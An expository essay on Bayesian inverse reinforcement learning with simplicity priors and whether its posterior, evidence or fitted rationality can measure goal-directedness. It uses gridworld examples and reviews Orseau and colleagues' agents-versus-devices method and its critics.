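# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with simplicity priors as a measure of goal-directedness

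## Inferring a reward function from behaviour by Bayes' rule

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. An observer watches the agent act in a known environment and looks for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, under which the behaviour makes sense. Bayesian IRL produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. The observer starts with a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing any behaviour, which often favours simple rewards.

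Engineers mostly want IRL for teaching machines by example. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists robotics, navigation in Google Maps and self-driving cars among the uses of non-Bayesian IRL. The Bayesian calculation also produces several numbers, some of which might measure goal-directedness, meaning whether a system pursues a goal at all and how strongly. Whether any of them does depends on the details of the model.

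### A robot on nine cells

A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three board. It can move north, east, south or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The cells are the states and the four moves are the actions. Together with the probability that each action leads from one state to another (here always 0 or 1) and a discount factor γ, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay, they form a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, one policy is to go east until the wall and then north, and another is to choose each of the four moves with probability 1/4 in every cell.

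Suppose the top right cell gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends there, the other eight cells give none, and γ is 0.9. Once in that cell, the robot can stay forever by pushing against the wall, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Its maximum is 9 from one cell away, 8.1 from two cells away, and 6.561 from the starting corner, which is four moves away.

The Q-value of an action is the expected total discounted reward if the robot takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. At the start, moving north and moving east both have a Q-value of 6.561. Moving south or west has a Q-value of 5.905, because the robot hits a wall and wastes a step.

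Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early methods for IRL when the observed behaviour is optimal.

### The model of Ramachandran and Amir

Real agents make mistakes, and observers rarely see a whole policy. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both troubles by treating each observed action as a piece of noisy evidence about the reward. Write Q(s, a; R) for the Q-value of action a in state s under reward R. The probability of seeing the agent take a is then

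P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b; R)),

where the sum runs over every action b that the agent could have taken. This is the Boltzmann-rational likelihood. Better actions are more probable, and the rationality parameter β sets how much more. At β = 0 every action has the same probability. As β goes to infinity only the best actions survive. On the board with the reward in the top right corner, β = 1 gives north and east a probability of 0.33 each at the start, and south and west 0.17 each. At β = 5 the figures are 0.48 and 0.02.

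Ramachandran and Amir (2007) wrote α for this parameter and described it as the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. They left the normalising constant unspecified. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it out as the sum over actions and used the letter β. Bajgar and colleagues call this form standard. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still uses an exponential rule of the same form.

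For a whole record D of states and actions, the probabilities multiply:

P(D | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R).

The probabilities of the observed actions can be multiplied because Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent's policy is stationary, meaning it does not change over time. They also assume that the agent is trying to collect reward, not exploring. A robot that still explores, or that changes its policy partway through the observations, does not fit the model.

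Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior P(R):

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each reward given the behaviour.

For example, suppose β is 1 and the observer considers four reward functions, each with a single rewarded corner and a prior probability of one quarter. One robot goes east, east, north, north and finishes in the top right corner. Another goes east, north, west, south and finishes where it began.

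| Rewarded corner | Likelihood, direct path | Posterior, direct path | Likelihood, loop | Posterior, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 0.0324 | 86.1% | 0.0010 | 12.9% |
| Bottom right | 0.0040 | 10.6% | 0.0016 | 20.8% |
| Top left | 0.0011 | 3.0% | 0.0016 | 20.8% |
| Bottom left | 0.0001 | 0.4% | 0.0034 | 45.5% |

After four moves, the top right corner is clearly the most probable goal for the robot that went there. The bottom right corner still has some probability because the robot's first two moves led straight to it.

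### The priors

A prior over only the four corners is a toy example. In general, a reward function on nine cells consists of nine real numbers, and the observer needs a prior over all of them. When nothing else is known, Ramachandran and Amir draw the reward r of each state independently from the same distribution, and they suggest several distributions for different problems.

An observer with no opinion about r can use the uniform prior, which gives equal density to every value between −Rmax and Rmax. An observer who does not want to set a bound can use a flat prior over all real numbers, though its integral is infinite.

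Many practical problems have what they call parsimonious rewards, where most states have rewards near zero. For these they suggest a Gaussian prior, with density proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), or a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ). Both peak at zero. The Laplace prior has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so it better suits a reward with many entries near zero and a few large ones.

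Planning problems are different again, since a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. Here they propose a Beta prior, with density proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)) for x = r/Rmax, which piles up at both ends of the range. (The formula is symmetric, so taken literally it makes high rewards just as common as low ones. The reason they give for it would call for a lopsided version.)

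They also built one prior from domain knowledge. In adventure games, where an agent collects treasure and avoids traps, neighbouring states tend to have related rewards. An Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, links each state's reward to those of its neighbours. In their experiments, it recovered the true rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors did.

A sparsity prior favours reward functions with few non-zero, or few large, entries. A complexity prior favours reward functions that are short to describe, giving each a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its description length in bits. The two priors can favour different reward functions. For example, a reward of 1 on every white square of a chessboard is short to describe but not at all sparse.

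IRL methods favoured simple rewards before they used Bayes' rule. Ng and Russell's method for a fully known policy considers only rewards that make the policy optimal. Among these, it maximises the gap in value between the best action and the next best, minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, this penalty favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. Ramachandran and Amir connect the method to Bayesian IRL by stating a theorem that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior.

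They print no proof, but half of the match is easy to see. The logarithm of the Laplace density is, up to a constant, minus |r|/2σ, so adding it up over the states gives a penalty on the sum of absolute rewards. The penalty, introduced as a heuristic for tidying the answer, is therefore equivalent to an assumption about which rewards are likely. Choi and Kim later classified more algorithms this way. In their scheme, Ng and Russell's other method, for sampled trajectories, corresponds to a uniform prior, so the Laplace result does not cover everything in the 2000 paper.

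### Why the behaviour does not settle the reward

The inference needs a prior because behaviour does not determine the reward. A large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. The worst case is a reward that is the same everywhere, which Choi and Kim point out makes every policy optimal. Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial example, a four-state MDP in which the agent keeps returning to a state that leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of the three would explain the behaviour.

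The noisy likelihood removes part of this ambiguity. Under a constant reward all actions have equal Q-values, so the Boltzmann rule makes them equally probable, and orderly behaviour is evidence against such a reward. But most of the ambiguity remains. If the reward on the nine-cell board depends on the action as well as the cell, it has 36 free numbers, one for each of the four actions in each cell. A policy has only 27, three per cell, because the four probabilities must sum to one. Even unlimited data would therefore leave nine degrees of freedom in the reward undetermined.

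Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the exact version. They study agents that get a bonus for keeping their choices random, which leads to a rule of the Boltzmann kind. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward makes π the best policy and v the value of each state:

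R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where λ is the weight of the bonus and s′ is the next state. Change v and the reward changes, while the policy stays put.

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood also cannot single out one reward, because many rewards produce the same policy π. For any numbers c(s), the Q-values Q(s, a) = ln π(a | s)/β + c(s) give exactly π in the Boltzmann formula, since the c(s) cancel. Bajgar and colleagues use the fact that Q-values determine rewards, through R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)], where the maximum is over the next action a′. Every choice of c therefore gives a reward that reproduces π.

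The construction does not require π to be sensible. A robot that walks in circles has a reward that fits it perfectly, and so does one that bumps into the north wall on 60% of its moves. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence of a goal unless something limits the choice of rewards. One limit is to make the reward depend only on the cell, so that nine numbers must account for 27. Another is a prior that gives strange rewards low probability. If two rewards give every action the same probability, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities, however much behaviour is observed.

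Cao and colleagues show that one can recover a reward function, up to an added constant, by observing two agents that share it but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. A single record from one environment does not determine the reward this precisely, and more data of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity.

Researchers disagree about how to reduce the posterior to a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean, because the posterior usually has several peaks and the highest need not be typical. Choi and Kim prefer the highest peak and give a counterexample to the mean. In a chain of five states, with a prior centred on the true reward, the posterior mean implies the wrong action in the leftmost state, because it averages over too many rewards that do not fit the behaviour.

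### Evidence and log odds

The denominator of Bayes' rule, P(D), has received no attention so far, and someone who wants only the reward can safely ignore it. It is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the prior on rewards:

P(D) = Σ P(D | R) P(R),

with an integral in place of the sum when rewards vary continuously. Statisticians call it the evidence, or the marginal likelihood. For the direct path on the board it is the average of the four likelihoods in the table, 0.0094. For the loop it is 0.0019.

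A robot that chooses its moves by tossing coins provides a baseline for those numbers. It produces any particular sequence of four moves with probability (1/4)⁴, or 0.0039. The log odds between two models is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their evidence, measured in nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7. The log odds favour the four-corner model over coin-tossing by 0.88 nats on the direct path, but favour coin-tossing by 0.73 nats on the loop.

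Averaging over the four corners lowers the evidence, because three of them fit the path badly. An observer who knew in advance that the top right corner was the goal would have given the direct path a probability of 0.0324, more than eight times the coin-tosser's. The observer who spread belief over all four corners gives it a probability only 2.4 times the coin-tosser's. This penalty for not knowing the goal beforehand grows with the number of candidate goals.

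### Three numbers that might serve as a score

The calculation offers three candidates for a measure of goal-directedness: the posterior mass on simple rewards, the evidence, and the fitted value of β.

High posterior mass on simple rewards does not show that a system is goal-directed, because a posterior sums to one whatever the behaviour was. It seems the most natural measure, since simple rewards should end up with most of the probability if a simple goal explains what the system does. But Bayes' rule only divides probability among the listed rewards, with no option for "none of these". The loop in the table has a most probable goal, at 45.5%, and it would still have one if coin tosses had chosen every move. Random behaviour can even produce a confident posterior. After a few hundred coin-tossed moves, chance differences between the corners will usually have added up until one corner has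 nearly all the probability.

Adding a reward of zero everywhere to the list makes the problem worse. This is the simplest possible reward, and under the Boltzmann rule it predicts that the agent chooses actions uniformly at random. With equal priors on all five rewards, it takes 34% of the posterior after the loop, more than any corner, and 9% after the direct path. On a long random walk, its share would approach 100%. Unless the score excludes such rewards, a high posterior mass on simple rewards may therefore indicate aimlessness. If the score does exclude them, the posterior again only divides belief among goals.

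The evidence does not have this fault, since it does not have to sum to one over reward functions. But the raw evidence depends on the length of the record. Every added move multiplies in another probability below one, so a long record of flawless behaviour can easily have less evidence than a short record of muddled behaviour. The evidence therefore needs to be compared with that of a model that predicts the same actions without assuming a goal, and much of the argument over this measure is about which model to use.

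The fitted β is the value that makes the observed actions most probable. It has a natural zero, at which actions don't depend on value. For the direct path and the top right reward, the fit has no finite maximum, because all four moves were optimal and a higher β always fits better. For the loop and the bottom left reward, the best β is about 0.4. This is low but not zero, and a robot moving at random could easily have produced it, because the record is so short and the observer picks the most favourable corner after seeing the moves. The fitted β also depends on the units of reward, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

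### The intentional stance

All three candidates rest on an idea from the philosophy of mind that Daniel Dennett introduced in *Intentional Systems* (1971). In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he defined the intentional stance as the strategy of attributing beliefs and desires to a system, then predicting that it will do what would be rational given them. Any system that people can predict and explain in this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". On this view, attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps prediction, even if nobody has found a goal inside the system. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), quotes a passage in which Dennett sets a stricter standard, calling some computers intentional systems because the stance predicts their behaviour "most efficiently", which implies a comparison with other ways of predicting it. For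 example, one can predict a falling stone by supposing that it wants to reach the ground, but mechanics predicts its fall better without attributing wants to it.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave the intentional stance a Bayesian form and tested it as a theory of how people infer goals from movement. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a small circle travel through a maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was at several points on the way. The model estimated the same probabilities using a Boltzmann rule for the circle's moves and a prior over goals. Its three versions allowed a single fixed destination, a destination that could change, or a subgoal on the way. They also tested a simple heuristic based only on the latest move. People's ratings correlated best with the changing-destination version (0.97), almost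 as well with the heuristic (0.96), and less well with the fixed-destination version (0.82).

β measures noise relative to the goals a model permits. In that experiment, the fixed-destination model matched people's ratings best at β = 0.5 and the changing-destination model at β = 2, for the same paths and the same ratings. If an agent can have only one destination, a detour has to count as noise, but much of that noise disappears if the agent can change its mind. Baker and colleagues fitted β to people's judgements, not to the circle's own moves, but an observer fitting it to behaviour should expect the same effect.

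They also computed each model's evidence from the paths themselves. The changing-destination model had the most evidence in the first two experiments. The subgoal model had the most in the third, where the paths kept passing through the same intermediate point, with a log evidence of −236.5 against −294.3 for the changing-destination model. In every experiment, the model with the most evidence also matched people's judgements most closely.

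But all of these models assume a goal. Even the heuristic does, because it is a special case of the changing-destination model in which the goal can change after every step. The participants didn't have to decide whether the circle had a goal either, because the experimenters had told them it was an intelligent alien. Baker and colleagues sketch how a model could infer whether there is a goal. An added top level would compare intentional action with the motion of inanimate things and of animals without intentions, based on how well each explains the movement.

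## The view that evidence against a goal-free model is the measure

Baker and colleagues only sketched the level at which an observer decides whether a movement has a goal at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) built that level in *Agents and Devices*. They calculate whether a family of models with goals predicts a system's behaviour better than a family without goals. They call the models with goals agents and the goal-free models devices. A device maps inputs directly to outputs, whereas an agent picks outputs that maximise some function, perhaps with occasional mistakes.

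Orseau and colleagues think that anyone can describe any physical system both as an agent and as a device, and that the useful question is how much sense each description makes to a particular observer. The answer is a subjective probability, which depends on what the observer already knows and can compute.

A thermostat, an example borrowed from Dennett, is a borderline case because the rule "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a clearer case. Its policy network is purely reactive (a board position goes in and a move comes out), yet it plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. On this view, the network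 is a good candidate for an agent even if it does no planning.

### Two averages and a posterior

Write x for the inputs that a system has received and y for its outputs. Each device d gives those outputs some probability d(y | x). The observer doesn't know which device to expect, so the goal-free model is an average over all of them, with prior weights that sum to one:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x).

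The model with goals is built the same way. Each goal u is a utility function, which does the job of a reward function, and has a policy π_u that pursues it:

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u π_u(y | x).

M_g is the evidence of Bayesian IRL under another name, and M_d is the evidence for the goal-free rival. Orseau and colleagues give the two families a prior probability of one half each, so Bayes' rule reduces to

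P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The log odds for an agent are then ln M_g − ln M_d. Log odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%, 3 nats to 95%, and 7 nats to 99.9%.

An extra move lowers both averages, so a long record no longer counts against a system as it did with the raw evidence. The devices also face a penalty similar to the one for not knowing the goal beforehand, because a family of devices flexible enough to fit anything has a low M_d.

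### Averaging over the noise

Orseau and colleagues use ε-greedy agents instead of the Boltzmann rule. With probability 1 − ε, these agents take one of the best actions, and with probability ε they take one of the others, choosing evenly within each group. This is cruder than the Boltzmann rule because a slightly inferior action is as likely as a disastrous one. However, the units of reward don't matter, because doubling every reward leaves the best actions the same.

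The other benefit is that the observer does not have to know ε or fit it. Suppose that T⁺ of the T observed actions were optimal for goal u, and T⁻ were not. For a fixed ε, the probability of the record is

K (1 − ε)^T⁺ ε^T⁻,

where K is a product with one factor per step. The factor is one over the number of best actions if the system took one of them, and one over the number of remaining actions if it did not. Since K doesn't contain ε, it stays outside the integral. With a uniform prior on ε between 0 and 1, the rest is a standard integral, the Beta function, and the result is

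π_u(y | x) = K × T⁺! T⁻! / (T + 1)!

The Boltzmann rule offers no such shortcut in general, because its normalising sum changes with β in a different way in each state.

On the nine-cell board, the robot that goes east, east, north, north makes four optimal moves for the top right corner. It had two equally good options at each of the first two steps and one at each of the last two, so K is 1/4. The factorials give 1/5, so the path has probability 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20 for that corner. Averaged over the four corners, the probability is 1/64, four times the probability under coin-tossing. If coin-tossing were the only device, the posterior probability of an agent would be 80%.

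The same calculation has the odd side effect of treating consistent avoidance of a goal as regular behaviour, just like pursuit. This happens because the formula is symmetric in T⁺ and T⁻. The robot never makes a good move for the bottom left corner, yet the path has a probability of 1/180 with that corner as the goal, the same as with the bottom right corner, which the robot visits. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the path's probability with the bottom left corner as the goal was only 0.0001. An observer could remove the effect with a prior that keeps ε below the error rate of random choice.

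### A universal prior and the price of an interpreter

Ideally, Orseau and colleagues would weight devices using a prior that goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on induction in the 1960s. It covers every computable device and weights each by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of bits needed to describe the device in a fixed programming language. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so the weighted average over all devices does almost as well as the best device. If that device takes 100 bits to describe, the observer loses at most 100 bits by not knowing it in advance, however long the record.

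But a prior that covers every program also covers programs that plan. One of them takes the description of a goal, works out the best actions and outputs them. Call its length c. Attach a goal with a description of ℓ(u) bits, and the result is a device that behaves exactly like the agent with that goal, at a weight of about 2^(−c − ℓ(u)). If the agents have weights 2^(−ℓ(u)), adding up over all goals gives

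M_d ≥ 2^(−c) M_g.

The log odds for an agent can therefore never exceed c ln 2. As Orseau and colleagues explain, describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most the length of an interpreter for agents.

A planner of 1,000 bits would set the cap at 693 nats, far above any score in their experiments, so the cap may be harmless for a short record. But c depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planning command, c is only a few bits, and no amount of purposeful behaviour could make an observer using that language confident that it was watching an agent. Enough data would normally outweigh a prior, but the limit set by the language remains however much data the observer collects. Someone who regards agency as relative to the observer may find that acceptable.

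They get around the cap with the speed prior, a computable relative of Solomonoff's prior that also accounts for how long a program takes to produce its output. Planning is slow, so the speed prior gives a device with a planner inside a lower probability, and the cap rises. This creates the opposite problem. The agent model gets no penalty for planning, since the observer solves for the best actions without counting the time. If every device's behavior fits some goal, for example one that rewards exactly the actions the device takes, then everything may look like an agent.

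To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of each goal from 2^(−ℓ(u)) to 2^(−2ℓ(u)). Suppose a device is a table of L bits. A goal that copies the table also takes about L bits, but the new weights give it a penalty of 2L bits, so the device gets more weight unless its running time adds a penalty of more than L bits. Short goals lose little. The penalty for a 10-bit goal, for example, rises from 10 bits to 20.

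The paper gives the factor of two only as an example and does not derive it. The factor also penalises goals that are complicated but real. A goal that needs 1,000 bits to describe would carry an extra 1,000-bit penalty, and an agent with that goal would have to show enough additional purposeful behaviour to offset it.

### Seven scores on a grid

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a small grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenter chooses the triangle's route. The experiments use none of these universal priors. The agent model has four goals, one per balloon, each with a weight of one quarter. For each goal, Orseau and colleagues compute the best actions on the true map.

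Their devices are much more limited. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 contexts, and a deterministic device assigns one action to each. To allow for noise, Orseau and colleagues give each context its own unknown probabilities for the four actions and average over them with a uniform prior.

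If a context has come up n times and the triangle took a certain action in k of them, the device model gives that action a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. For an action the triangle takes every time, the probability is 1/4 on the first visit, 2/5 on the second and 1/2 on the third. The device model therefore learns habits quickly, but only in contexts that recur.

The scores below are negative log likelihoods in nats, so a lower score means a better prediction.

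| Behaviour | Device model | Agent model | Log odds for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | −19.47 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | +6.85 |
| Detour to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | +11.49 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | −25.46 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | −2.47 |
| Changing goals, model with one fixed goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | −27.66 |
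| Changing goals, model with switching | 64.49 | 30.30 | +34.18 |

(The log odds here are differences between the two scores. For wall-following, the paper prints 17.24 where its own likelihoods imply 25.46. The verdict is the same.)

Most of these verdicts agree with intuition. Circling needs about four contexts, each visited about six times, which gives a loss of close to 18 nats under the counting rule. A rule such as "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts wall-following well and none of the four goals does, even though an observer could easily say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. The detour is still classed as agent behavior, although it takes 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps. The detour even scores higher than the perfect trip to the magenta balloon, so the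 log odds do not simply measure competence.

The random walk is less reassuring, because its posterior is 92% for a device even though the device model predicts it badly. Giving each of the four moves equal probability yields a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386 nats, per step, which is 138.63 nats over 100 steps. Both models do worse than that. The device model comes out ahead only because it assigns less probability to patterns that aren't there, and the posterior doesn't allow for neither model being right. The 92% alone doesn't show how poorly both models predict the walk, so a report of the posterior needs to include the two likelihoods.

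### When the goal changes

In one run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Whichever single fixed goal we assume, a large part of the route is a mistake, and the device model is ahead by nearly 28 nats. Baker and colleagues had found that people often attribute a change of goal in such cases. Orseau and colleagues therefore add a switching prior, which averages over all sequences of goals. The agent switches goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so switches become rarer over time.

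The extra freedom adds only a small penalty when the goal stays the same, at most ln(t + 1) nats by step t, which is under 5 nats after 100 steps. Each switch adds a penalty of about ln(t + 1) plus the logarithm of the number of policies to choose from. Orseau and colleagues could not combine the prior with their integral over ε, so they averaged over 50 evenly spaced values of ε.

With switching allowed, the agent model improves by almost 62 nats and the verdict reverses. Switching reportedly made little difference on the other routes, which is some defence against the charge that it was added to rescue one result. Still, the same 64.49 nats from the device can be overwhelming evidence for or against an agent, depending on the agent model. A low score may only mean that the observer left the right kind of goal out of that model.

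### The choice of rival

The choice of device model matters just as much. Suppose a triangle goes north along a corridor for ten steps to a balloon, with only one best move at each step. The agent model predicts this with a log loss of at most 3.78 nats, which is the logarithm of 44, the product of a factor of 4 for the unknown goal and 11 for the unknown ε. If the device model is coin-tossing, its loss is 13.86 nats, so the agent model is ahead by at least 10 nats.

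If the rival is instead the 24-context model, and the triangle already faces north in an empty corridor, the same context comes up ten times with the same response. The model's log loss is 5.66 nats, and the lead falls to 1.9. A third rival is a table with a separate entry for each position on the map. It contains far more policies, including the best one for every balloon, but no position recurs on a single trip, so the table learns nothing. Its log loss is 13.86 nats, the same as coin-tossing. A rival that contains more policies is therefore not necessarily stronger, because its strength depends on the regularity it can learn from the record at hand.

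The published scores also depend on the choice of goal-free model. If that model were coin-tossing, the detour would favour an agent by 19.5 nats instead of 11.5, and circling would count against an agent by 2.8 nats instead of 19.5.

The experiments also favor the agent model by giving it the whole map, while the devices sense only one cell. When a route depends on something two cells away, only the agent model can use that information. The agent model's success may then show that the triangle responds to distant things, which a goal would explain, but so might a device that could sense more cells. The general theory allows such devices, as well as agents that are still learning about their environment, but the experiments test neither.

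Because of this, a win over the 24-context model only weakly supports the intentional stance over the physical stance. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, describe the physical stance as prediction from the dynamical laws of a system's microscopic constituents, whereas the 24-context model is only a table of reactions. They cite a quantitative method for comparing the stances, but they instead check whether one can map a machine's internal states to beliefs that change according to Bayes' rule, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. This check needs no rival model, but it requires complete knowledge of how the machine works inside, which an observer of behaviour lacks.

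### Accidents and adaptation

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so the method might classify it as an agent. They also argue that in very simple settings there is nothing to compress, because the description of the behaviour is already as short as it can be.

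The formulas confirm the point about simple settings. Suppose a system repeatedly chooses left or right, the goal is to be on one side, and the device has a single context. Both models then give every record the same probability, T⁺! T⁻!/(T + 1)!. The posterior therefore stays at 50%, even if the system goes left a million times in a row.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, with cheese probably in the right-hand one. If the experimenter moves the cheese and the mouse learns of it, the mouse changes direction. A rock does not adapt in this way when it is put in a wider pipe.

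Part of this test fits within Orseau and colleagues' framework. Suppose the cheese is on the left in ten trials and on the right in ten others, and the mouse goes to it every time. The goal "get the cheese" predicts this record better than the device with one context, which treats it as an even mixture of left and right. The goal also has a small lead over a device that can distinguish the two cheese positions, 1.75 nats if cheese is the only candidate goal, because the device has to learn two reactions and the goal covers both. So the objection is strongest when the record comes from one unchanging environment, as it does for all seven scores on the grid.

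Researchers still disagree about systems that have stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, because it will not adapt when its actions begin to have different effects, although they count the training process that produced it as one. Orseau and colleagues hold that AlphaGo's policy network, which is such a frozen policy, strongly invites the intentional stance. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because Orseau and colleagues ask whether a goal predicts the behaviour, while Kenton and colleagues ask whether its consequences control it.

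Incompetence causes a different kind of error. The essay *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a sugar-water trap. The wasp presumably wanted sugar, but a goal of ending up in the trap fits its path better. Similarly, a chess player who usually loses may look like they are trying to lose. The ε-greedy model allows only for random mistakes, spread evenly over the inferior actions, whereas the wasp's mistake is systematic. The essay proposes adding the agent's limits to the explanation, such as how far ahead it can search or what it wrongly believes, and penalizing the explanation for their complexity. This would make the agent model more realistic, but also more flexible and harder to refute.

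### People as a standard of comparison

Orseau and colleagues did not compare their scores with human judgement, though they say doing so would be informative. Psychologists have run related experiments. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 adults a map on which someone took the shortest route from work to home, either twice or eight times. When a shortcut then opened, 94% of those who had seen two trips expected the person to take it, as did 86% of those who had seen eight.

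When the person stuck to the old route, 43% of the first group and 57% of the second mentioned habit or routine in their explanations. So people weigh a goal-free explanation against a goal, and repetition moves them towards it, as it would in the device model. But they start with a strong preference for planning. In a follow-up with 51 people who read explicitly about habits, the estimated chance of staying on the old route was still below one half after 20 repetitions. Equal prior odds might therefore be a poor match for people judging a commuter, though a triangle on a grid could be different.

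In *Mental inference*, Burger and Jara-Ettinger come closer to the comparison in *Agents and Devices*. They model how people attribute minds as Bayesian inference over several kinds of model that could have generated a movement. Participants who watched short videos of moving shapes could judge the agents' mental capacities accurately within a few seconds. This supports the idea that people choose between types of mind based on behaviour, but it does not test whether they would separate agents from devices where the log odds cross zero.

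### Later replies and applications

One reply comes from Simon McGregor, a co-author of the 2018 paper, which lists him as Simon McGregor McGill. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) let the observer attribute to a system both a goal and possibly false beliefs about its environment. They show that every system can then be interpreted as an ideally rational agent in at least one way, though that interpretation may be trivial. They regard the mechanical and goal-based descriptions as two explanations of the same behaviour rather than competing hypotheses.

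McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give the proofs in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. For a deterministic system, they construct an imaginary environment that offers a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as the system keeps to its actual behaviour, and no chance once it deviates. That behaviour is therefore the only optimal one. They say the 2018 method assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents, and they question whether anyone can in principle tell the two apart in this way.

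This affects the interpretation of the score more than the score itself. Orseau and colleagues also assume that both descriptions are always available, and they rely on the prior to give contrived ones a low probability. The imaginary environment has to contain the system's entire behaviour, so its description is at least about as long as the behaviour's. However, with equal priors, a posterior of 99.9% for "agent" means only that one weighted average of predictions gave the observed behaviour about a thousand times the probability that another did. It doesn't mean that the system is almost certainly one kind of thing and not another.

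The closest application, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), simplifies the approach. Xu and Rivera generate some policies at random and others by drawing a random reward function and solving for its best policy. They define a policy's goal-directedness as its probability under the reward-based procedure divided by its probability under random choice. Calculating either probability directly would be hard, so they train a classifier on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having come from a reward function, the ratio is p/(1 − p). They call the device average of Orseau and colleagues more elegant than their own random baseline.

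In small deterministic environments with ten states and four actions, the classifier could tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often. A classifier that has learned this difference has not necessarily learned to detect goals, and a later test suggests as much. Xu and Rivera took policies trained to drive a simulated taxi and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

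They also tried environments with random transition probabilities. They drew 10,000 reward functions and solved for the best policy for each. The most common policy came up only one to three times, even with sparser rewards. In such an environment, averaging over goals spreads probability over policies almost as evenly as random choice does, so the two models make nearly the same predictions and the log odds stay close to zero. A comparison with a goal-free model works only if many goals in the environment share the same few best policies, or if the prior concentrates on a few goals. The grid with four balloons had such a prior, because Orseau and colleagues had picked the goals by hand.

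Xu and Rivera also worried that random policies could be too easy to recognise, which would push the classifier's outputs close to 0 or 1 and make the ratio numerically unreliable. They suggested a chain of intermediate baselines, such as placing policies for dense rewards between random policies and policies for sparse rewards. Multiplying the ratios along the chain gives the same score in theory, and each classifier has a harder and more informative task. In their small environments, though, the classifier could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

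Recent work on language-model agents often measures goal-directedness without comparison to a goal-free model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says the natural behavioural test is to assess an agent's actions relative to a candidate goal, often by comparing them with an optimal policy. It combines such tests with probes of the model's internal representations. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) names Orseau and colleagues' paper as the closest work to its own, but replaces ε-greedy noise with a model of behaviour derived from the principle of maximum entropy. It also measures the extent to which a system can be seen as optimising a goal, rather than whether the system is an agent or a device.

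## The view that predictive gain at the best-fitting temperature is the measure

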